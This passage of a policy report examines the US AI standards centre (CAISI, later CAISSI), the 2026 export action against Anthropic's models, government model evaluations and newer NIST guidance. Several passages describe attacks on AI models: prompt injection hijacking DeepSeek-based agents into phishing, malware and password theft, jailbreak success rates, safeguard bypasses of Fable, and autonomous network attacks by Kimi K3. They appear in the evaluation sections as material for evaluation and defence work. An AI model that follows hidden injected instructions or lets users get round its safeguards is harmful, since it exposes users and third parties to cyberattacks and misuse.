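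Other critics disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the structure sound but regretted that Trump had not made it mandatory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and having NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing those criteria would return NIST to its job under Biden, which was to write public guidance for others to apply.

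The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had not published it by the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition from the left and the right called for its release. Small developers could download NIST's misuse guidance. By contrast, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had seen the White House framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

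### The action against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

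The letter was an "is informed" notice. Under its export rules, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a notice to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first consulting the public. The bureau had used these notices to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein considers this the first time the government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

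The ban's legal basis is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, yet applied the ban to foreigners from all countries. It is also unclear whether using Fable involves an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as one, but a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory may copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, but the bureau's own earlier rules weaken that reply because they do not treat potential access alone as a release. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June.

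The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government had known of these flaws before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

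Anthropic argued in effect that its model added little to what an attacker could already do, which is an argument about marginal risk. Sacks was arguing about the severity of the harm and the weakness of a safeguard. The second draft has practices for assessing marginal risk, severity and safeguards. Both sides would have known from it what evidence to bring, but it would not have settled the dispute, because AISI set no limit on acceptable risk. Rozenshtein instead describes a letter without standards, based on contested technical facts, during a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

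### Licensing in practice

Both models were available again on 1 July, but debate turned to whether the government had created a licensing system without saying so. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article from October, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system, referring to both the action against Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The framework was still unpublished, so Conner could not establish which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether a company that follows it may still share models with foreign governments.

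*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) provides more evidence for this view. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration had begun deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, and Trump's June order expressly disclaims any licensing power.

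The word "licensing" is literally accurate for the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July, when Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its products. The evidence for licensing since then is weaker, consisting of a government request, two anonymous sources and a framework that outsiders cannot read. Companies that have watched Commerce shut down a rival's models in an evening may find it hard to refuse a request, even if the order says participation is voluntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided that it relied on outside assessment and that there was protection against political favouritism.

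CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and guidelines, but none of these changes made it a regulator. The export-control bureau had the power to stop Anthropic, and the NSA has the power to designate covered models.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By the next day NIST had relabelled its main AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017), though the menu still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Some other agencies still wrote "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence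 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The government's term "super intelligence" is broader than the ordinary one, which means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds at nearly everything. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, told grant applicants in its *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the new term has the definition Congress had already given "artificial intelligence". The policy put "Super" in brackets where the law says "artificial". That definition covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

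Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period ended on 28 November, and a week later Giella found that the term's meaning was still causing confusion. A definition limited to the most capable systems could eventually affect which models the centre works on.

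The centre's duties appear to be unchanged so far. No new list of tasks seems to have come with the new name, so the six that Lutnick listed in June 2025 remain the fullest public account of what the centre is for. NIST's legal mission has not changed either, because the statute still uses the term "artificial intelligence" and only Congress can amend it.

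## What does the centre test, and can testing do the work of guidance?

The centre tests AI models for dangerous abilities, especially hacking, and for weak safeguards. By May 2026 it had agreements with five American developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, but its main public reports of 2025 and 2026 are about Chinese models. Government testing can cover much of one of the misuse guidance's seven objectives, measurement, and a little of some others. Developers cannot learn from testing how to plan, how to keep their models from being stolen or how to watch for misuse after release.

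### The agreements with developers

The institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements let the centre test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and do research with the developers. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. Some of the centre's roughly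 40 evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased in May.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a broader project, in which Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial assessments. In these assessments, testers look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a system. If Microsoft and NIST published the materials, other developers could use them much as they might have used the misuse guidance. Microsoft promised to share what it learned but did not say how much or when.

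Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the government is required to act on the test results. Transformer also reported that the Commerce Department removed the web page about the three new agreements in May without explanation.

In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Two sources told Transformer that testing continued. In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). The centre published an evaluation of a Chinese model on 23 July, so the pause was short, at least for foreign models. It is not clear whether it still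 applies to American ones.

### Five public evaluations

All five of the evaluations below are of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American models appear in them for comparison.

| Model tested | Report | Capability | Safeguards, security or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests; US models answered 8% |
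| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models | Matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the US frontier | No results in the report |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Never refused in ten tasks that involved writing exploits |
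| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated attack on average; best US models completed 28.5 | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

The first evaluation compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre had built some of these privately with universities and other agencies. It also tested "agents", models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

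That evaluation also measured price, downloads and political bias, which have little to do with misuse. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical reasoning. The published cyber scores are more mixed. Kimi scored 50.5 per cent to DeepSeek's 36.7 on one of the two hacking benchmarks, and both scored 40 per cent on the other.

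The safeguard tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) are the most relevant to the misuse guidance. Testers gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. They then gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, without stating a malicious purpose, and it never refused. AISI had warned of this problem in the second draft's cyber appendix.

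GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer counted against the model as much as a right one. The tests probably understate how easy the model is to misuse, because testers only tried different prompts, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can alter them to remove the refusals.

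The centre and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together. The hardest test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models had managed it in six and seven. The two organisations concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

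They published this four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out at least a month after that model's weights. Its cover is dated 8 July, but it cites a share valuation from 17 July, so it must have been published on or after that date. A report published after the weights can still help defenders and buyers, but it comes too late for anyone to withdraw the model.

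### How far can the scores be trusted?

The centre's most quoted figure is probably DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of eight months. To calculate it, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability *θ<sub>i</sub>* and each task *j* a difficulty *δ<sub>j</sub>*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *δ<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

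CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models and put the models' abilities on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds (10<sup>460/400</sup>), so it should solve about 93 per cent of tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. Overall, DeepSeek performed close to the level of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

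By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models that were only two months old. A sceptic might suspect that CAISI picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly, especially after Lutnick's remarks about the first evaluation. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also included two whose tasks were not public, so that developers could not easily have trained on them. To check that it was running the model properly, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test.

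The results fit CAISI's explanation. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on that public science test but by 34 on PortBench, a private programming test. However, DeepSeek may simply be worse at long programming tasks, and outsiders cannot check because CAISI has not released PortBench. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's score on the one cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks. But it also reported, in the Chinese models' favour, that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

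The safeguard comparison in the GLM-5.2 assessment is also uneven. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters, but the Chinese models without any. It chose these conditions to match how people would use each model, which is reasonable for models that people run themselves. But CAISI acknowledged that results might differ for customers of the Chinese companies' own online services, which it did not test.

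Small differences in set-up can matter too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on the Chrome benchmark in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint one, in the same month. This gap hardly affects a ranking, but it would matter if the government set a limit at, say, 23 per cent. In a November report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

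### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, published DualChem, a different kind of test that came out of the centre's work. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used either for legitimate research or to cause harm. DualChem was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the institute made in February 2025, while the misuse guidance was out for comment.

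Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose the benchmark's subject. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said in *Introducing DualChem* (2026) that government experts also helped set the scope and the categories of question. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Sehwag gave the example of how to synthesize a protein, since the same process can make something useful or dangerous.

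Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on the questions. A typical model answered about 50 per cent correctly, and the best about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered anyway. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

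That last result matters most for misuse, because it suggests that training a model to recognise danger may not make it act on that recognition. But answering a dual-use question can be appropriate, since most people who ask about chemistry have good reasons and would get little use from a model that refused every ambiguous question. DualChem can show that a model answers too freely, but the developer still has to decide whether to refuse, filter or limit the help to verified users, as AISI suggested.

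It is also hard to tell from the accuracy figures how dangerous a model is. A model that answers half the questions correctly might help a novice greatly or no more than a textbook would, and its wrong answers might mislead them. Researchers would need an uplift study to find out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a similar point about benchmarks in general. They usually measure whether a model can do a task, whereas CSIS wants tests for dangerous capabilities to follow something like the marginal-risk approach in the misuse guidance. The centre's colleagues at NIST published a draft on measuring uplift four weeks after DualChem.

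### Which objectives can testing cover?

A test gives the government, and sometimes the developer, information about one model at one point in time, while guidance is for every developer and covers the whole life of a model. The table compares the seven objectives of the second draft with what the centre does or could do under its agreements.

| Objective | Can government testing cover it? | What the developer still has to do |
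|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Partly: results for existing models help to forecast the next one | Work out who might misuse the model, and how |
| 2. Plan | No | Set protections, staff, money and a decision process |
| 3. Protect against theft | No: the published tests cover models, not company security | Secure the weights and limit staff access |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Mostly | Run its own tests, including uplift studies where needed |
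| 5. Decide on release | Partly: testers can show whether safeguards work | Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Slightly: later tests may find new weaknesses | Watch for misuse, close accounts, protect people who report problems |
| 7. Disclose | Slightly: the centre publishes some results | Explain its tests, safeguards and decision to the public |

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, signs an agreement and gives the centre its new model. Government biologists find that a simple rewording gets dangerous laboratory advice past the filter in a third of attempts. This is very useful, because Larkfield can repair the filter before release. But it has already trained the model and may have promised it to customers. If it had followed Objectives 1 and 2, it would have considered the novice attacker before training (Objective 1)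 and would already have a plan for a failed filter (Objective 2).

A rival with the same weak filter would learn nothing from Larkfield's test unless someone shared the results. If the rival had no agreement with the centre, it might not get a test of its own. But it could have downloaded the misuse guidance and followed the advice on testing safeguards.

One large advantage of testing is that a developer cannot satisfy it with paperwork. A company could follow all seven objectives, sincerely believe its safeguards were strong, and be wrong. Government testers might discover the weaknesses, particularly if they knew about attacks the company did not.

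There is little public evidence of how often the centre's tests change what companies do. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI. This may mean that CAISI's tests have less effect, though the companies may have kept its findings secret. The difference may also be partly due to money. Transformer put the centre's funds for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

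Testing also did not decide what happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The centre seems to have tested the newer model days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw it, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence.

### Confidential tests or public text

There are good reasons to keep some of this work confidential. AISI recognised in the second draft that a full account of a model's dangers could help attackers. Officials who know which weapons hostile groups are trying to build can design better tests, but they may not be able to explain their choices in public. Companies are also more likely to hand over an unreleased model that lacks safeguards if they trust the government to protect it.

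Tests also lose their value once developers have seen them. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test without gaining the ability behind it. He therefore thought it important to hold out the DualChem data, so that models had never seen the questions. NIST took a similar approach in July 2026, announcing a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Published guidance also ages quickly. The second draft describes what AI could do in January 2025, whereas testers can write a new task as soon as a new model requires one.

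One argument against relying on confidential tests is that they benefit few developers. The known agreements cover five of the largest, which already employ their own safety researchers. A small company or a university laboratory probably needs advice more, but it gets none from a result it cannot read.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Outsiders can question the eight-month figure for DeepSeek because CAISI published its formula, scores and settings, but they cannot do the same for the centre's dozens of unpublished evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions, and the same caution applies to unpublished tests of AI. Budd accepted that the National Security Agency had an important role, but thought that open results help other researchers build better tests and help businesses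 avoid unsafe models.

Officials may also withhold more information than security requires. The administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of those documents may be sensitive, but developers need to know at least which models the framework covers and what they should do, and that information isn't obviously useful to an attacker.

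Publishing the method while keeping the dangerous details private would answer much of the objection to public text. AISI recommended this to developers in the second draft, and CAISI did it with GLM-5.2, when it published how it scored answers to its biology questions but not the questions. Although there is a strong case for keeping test questions, detailed attack scenarios and some results confidential, that is a weak reason to have no public guidance. Most of the draft's advice is about matters such as budgets, access to model weights and protection for staff who report problems, and none of that would help anyone make a weapon.

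## Has newer NIST guidance taken its place?

Newer NIST guidance has only partly replaced the misuse guidance. During 2026 NIST published several documents on testing AI models, the subject of the misuse guidance's fourth objective, and others that touch on security, incidents and documentation. It does not appear to have published anything new on planning for misuse before training, or on deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the newer documents are also still drafts.

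### The November 2026 draft on uplift

The nearest thing to a successor is NIST Special Publication (SP) 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST announced the initial public draft on 24 November 2026. The centre, now called CAISSI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The comment period is 90 days, compared with 59 for the second draft of the misuse guidance.

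AISI had already recommended uplift studies in the misuse guidance, but that document also had to cover theft, release, monitoring and disclosure. Uplift studies are hard to do well, and a separate publication has room for the many details. They can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot study by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere. The pilot took place in a real laboratory because untrained people in biology are often held back by a lack of skill rather than knowledge, which a written test would not detect.

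Larkfield's result shows some of the problems that any guide to such studies has to deal with. How far the company can trust its uplift of 15 percentage points (35 per cent against 20) depends on how many people took part. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the success rates with and without the model, and each group has *n* people, the usual approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift is

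(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) / *n*].

With 20 people in each group, Larkfield would have seen seven successes against four, and the interval would run from about −12 to +42 points. Larkfield could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift, but the same data would be compatible with a model that triples a novice's chance of success. AISI's advice to use enough participants to rule out a worrying effect is expensive to follow, because Larkfield would need roughly 135 people in each group, all doing supervised laboratory work, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true uplift of 15 points.

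The choice of comparison group matters as much. Larkfield gave its second group only the internet. If it had also given them last year's best model, and 30 per cent had finished the task, the uplift would have been 5 points instead of 15. Both figures would be correct, but the 15 points measure what AI in general adds, while the 5 points measure what Larkfield's new model adds. A company that is free to choose its comparison can pick the one that makes its product look safer.

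Participants also break the rules of experiments. If a fifth of the internet-only group secretly used a chatbot at home and gained as much from it as the other group gained from Larkfield's model, the internet-only group's success rate would rise from 20 to 23 per cent, and the measured uplift would fall to 12 points although the model had not changed. Developers also keep replacing their models, and participants get better at using AI, so a study that takes months may describe a product that is no longer on sale and users who have since become more skilled.

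If NIST settled even a few of these questions, outsiders could compare different companies' uplift figures, which they can rarely do now. In this respect, SP 2400-801 could become more useful than the overlapping part of the misuse guidance.

It is less certain how much of the new work concerns misuse. NIST has also used "uplift" to mean a benefit. In March 2026 it announced a collaboration with OpenMined, which makes software for analysing data without exposing it, and gave "workforce or productivity uplift" as an example of what the research might help people measure. The title of SP 2400-801 mentions neither weapons nor misuse, and researchers could use the same study design to measure how much a model helps novices carry out attacks or helps junior staff do ordinary work such as accounting.

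Uplift studies also suit only some of the harms that the misuse guidance covered. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, the second draft covered models that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. In those cases the model produces the harmful material itself, and the user needs hardly any skill. A developer would learn little from comparing two groups of novices, and AISI warned that realistically simulating some kinds of misuse would be unethical.

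### What the number suggests

Until autumn 2026, NIST published this kind of guidance in a series labelled "NIST AI". On 9 November it released SP 2400-102, a new edition of the guide to attacks on AI systems that it had finalized in March 2025 as AI 100-2. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the new edition, builds on the "historical" AI 100-2 series, according to its announcement. NIST probably dropped the "NIST AI" label because of Executive Order 14434's rule on the term "super intelligence", which according to NIH also covers reports.

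No NIST statement has been found that connects the uplift draft to the misuse guidance, AI 800-1, but their numbers suggest a link. If NIST applied the same rule to the rest of the series as it did to the guide to attacks, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, the number it gave the uplift draft. NIST may therefore have replaced the misuse guidance with a narrower document about measurement. This inference rests only on the guide to attacks, for which NIST did state the link.

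The title of SP 2400-801 suggests that it follows from a different document. In January 2026 CAISI released AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests. In the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation. Uplift studies are one such type, and NIST announced SP 2400-801 in almost the same words. So the uplift draft may be the follow-up that CAISI expected to write, and its number may mean only that it was the first document in its part of the new series.

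The numbers NIST assigns next will make it easier to choose between these readings. If NIST finalizes AI 800-2 as SP 2400-802, it is probably carrying the old numbers over one by one, which would mean it gave the misuse guidance's number to another document. If SP 2400-802 is about something unrelated, we can infer little from the number 801. Neither outcome would formally withdraw the misuse guidance.

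### Benchmarks and what their scores mean

AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers tests in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. These tests have no human participants and are cheaper than uplift studies. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March.

The draft has a glossary and three sections. The first covers defining the purpose of an evaluation and choosing benchmarks to match. Larkfield wants to know whether its model could help a novice rescue a failed experiment, so a quiz on textbook biology would be a poor choice. The second section covers running the tests. Larkfield has to decide on settings including which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are switched on. The third covers analysing and reporting the results. If Larkfield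 publishes a score without those settings, nobody else can reproduce it or tell whether a rival's higher score reflects a more capable model or more generous settings. CAISI's two slightly different scores for GLM-5.2 on the Chrome benchmark show how easily such differences arise.

CAISI wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at AI developers, businesses that use AI and outside evaluators. It also wrote for people who read evaluation reports, such as officials deciding which system to buy. The misuse guidance, by contrast, advised people who run a company on budgets, security and release. Technical staff following AI 800-2 would have no say in most of those matters.

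AI 800-2 is also not specifically about misuse. A bank could use it to test a model that summarises contracts. This makes it useful to far more organisations than the misuse guidance, but a developer has to work out for itself which dangerous abilities to test for. AISI warned in the second draft of the misuse guidance that this is difficult, because information about some dangers is closely guarded and a company may have no access to people who understand them.

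CAISI acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation, and recommended them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. ExecutiveGov reported that the benchmarks work best on structured tasks with answers a machine can check, and less well where a person is involved. Misuse always involves a person, so for a misuse assessment AI 800-2 covers only the low-cost first round of tests under Practice 4.1 of the second draft.

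No final version of AI 800-2 was known by early December 2026, more than eight months after comments closed. AISI had revised its first misuse draft in about half that time. CAISI has therefore been slow with other guidance too, which slightly weakens the case that NIST singled out the misuse guidance. The comparison is imperfect because AISI was working under a president who wanted the guidance, and CAISI was also dealing with a new order, a new name and many more models to test.

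NIST issued AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in February 2026, according to *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026). Jamison describes AI 800-3 as a publication and AI 800-2 as a draft. AI 800-3 deals with a narrow question that many evaluators overlook, which is what a benchmark score measures.

NIST distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions from which those could have come. Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the chance that the model answers question *j* correctly. For a test of *J* questions,

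benchmark accuracy = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>J</sub>*) / *J*,

while generalized accuracy is the average of *p* over all the questions that somebody might have written.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that Larkfield's model takes a test of 100 questions and always gets the same 50 right and the other 50 wrong. It scores 50 per cent every time, so there is no uncertainty about its benchmark accuracy. But the 100 questions are only a sample. If the sample is random, the standard error of the generalized accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. If Larkfield repeated the test a thousand times and reported "50 per cent, with negligible error", that would be correct for benchmark accuracy but would understate the uncertainty about generalized accuracy.

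For misuse, the second quantity is nearly always the one that matters, because no attacker will ask exactly those 100 questions. The effect shrinks as tests get longer. For DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions, the same calculation gives a margin of about 4 points either side of a score of 50 per cent.

NIST highlights generalized linear mixed models for estimating such quantities. These statistical models treat some features of a test, such as each question's difficulty, as random draws from a wider population. The formula that CAISI later used to calculate DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag becomes a simple model of this kind if the difficulties *δ<sub>j</sub>* are drawn from a bell curve. Once evaluators have estimated how widely difficulty varies, they can calculate how an AI model would do on questions nobody has asked it yet. They can also see which questions in a benchmark are unusually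 hard or easy.

NIST notes that simpler methods remain common, and that mixed models quantify uncertainty more precisely only if the evaluator specifies them correctly. Suppose Larkfield's 100 questions come from ten experiments, with ten questions on each, and the AI model answers either all the questions on an experiment correctly or none of them. Larkfield then has ten independent pieces of information instead of 100. The interval around its score of 50 per cent should run from about 19 to 81, but a statistical model that ignored the grouping would give about 40 to 60.

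Generalized accuracy, however, extends only to *similar* questions. AISI noted in its second draft that success at one task may be poor evidence of success at another, even when the two look related, and that a danger suggested by a cheap benchmark sometimes disappears under more realistic conditions. Better statistics cannot solve this problem. Uplift studies come closer because they include a person and a physical task, which is a good reason for NIST to have taken them up next.

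### Security and incidents

Two groups of NIST documents overlap with the misuse guidance without having misuse as their main subject.

The first is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists the profile's three concerns as securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and defending against adversaries who use AI.

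Securing AI systems overlaps with Objective 3, protecting a model from theft, and so do the control overlays, for which NIST planned to draw on the misuse guidance. NIST was due to report progress on the overlays at a workshop in January 2026, according to NIST NCCoE's *Comment & Save the Date Now!*, an announcement from its cybersecurity centre. If NIST drew on the guidance as planned, some of AISI's advice may survive in the overlays even though the draft never became final.

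The profile's advice on defending against adversaries who use AI addresses misuse from the victim's side. A hospital could use it to prepare for attackers with AI tools. Larkfield, which makes such a tool, would need different advice, on whom to sell it to and what to do when a customer abuses it.

The new edition of the guide to attacks on AI systems falls between the two. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and describes ways to limit the damage. Comments are due by 18 December. One of its five authors is a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute. Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards is an attack, and the attacker may intend to misuse the model, so the guide could help developers describe and repair weak safeguards. But NIST intends it mainly as a common vocabulary for later practice guides.

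The second group is about incidents. In May 2026, following a request in the White House's AI Action Plan, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on what to do when something goes wrong with an AI system. It published the findings in November as IR 8621 and summarised the report in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Unlike most of NIST's recent work on security, the report explicitly covers harms from misuse, as well as malfunctions, unintended actions and attacks on AI systems.

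This overlaps with Objective 6, on monitoring and response. But the workshop report gives participants' views on existing practice and its gaps, and leaves guidance for later. It lists areas for future work, including an update of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, and new resources to help model developers prepare. (SP 800 is NIST's computer security series, and its number is unrelated to that of AI 800-1.) NIST also wants to clarify how responsibility is divided among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. If the customer whose account Larkfield closed had reached the model through another company's product, it would be less clear which firm should have noticed and which should have warned the DNA supplier.

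NIST still advises the companies that build the most capable models. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

### Documentation

A draft called *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* may succeed the last of the seven objectives, disclosure. It offers templates for describing datasets and models consistently, so that readers can compare them. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026, according to *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. NIST thinks the templates could particularly help organisations with limited resources.

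The draft was the first from a pilot programme called "Zero Drafts". NIST writes an early text, revises it after comments and hands it to a standards organisation as the basis for a voluntary standard. NIST may therefore never publish a final version, and the standards organisation could change the text considerably.

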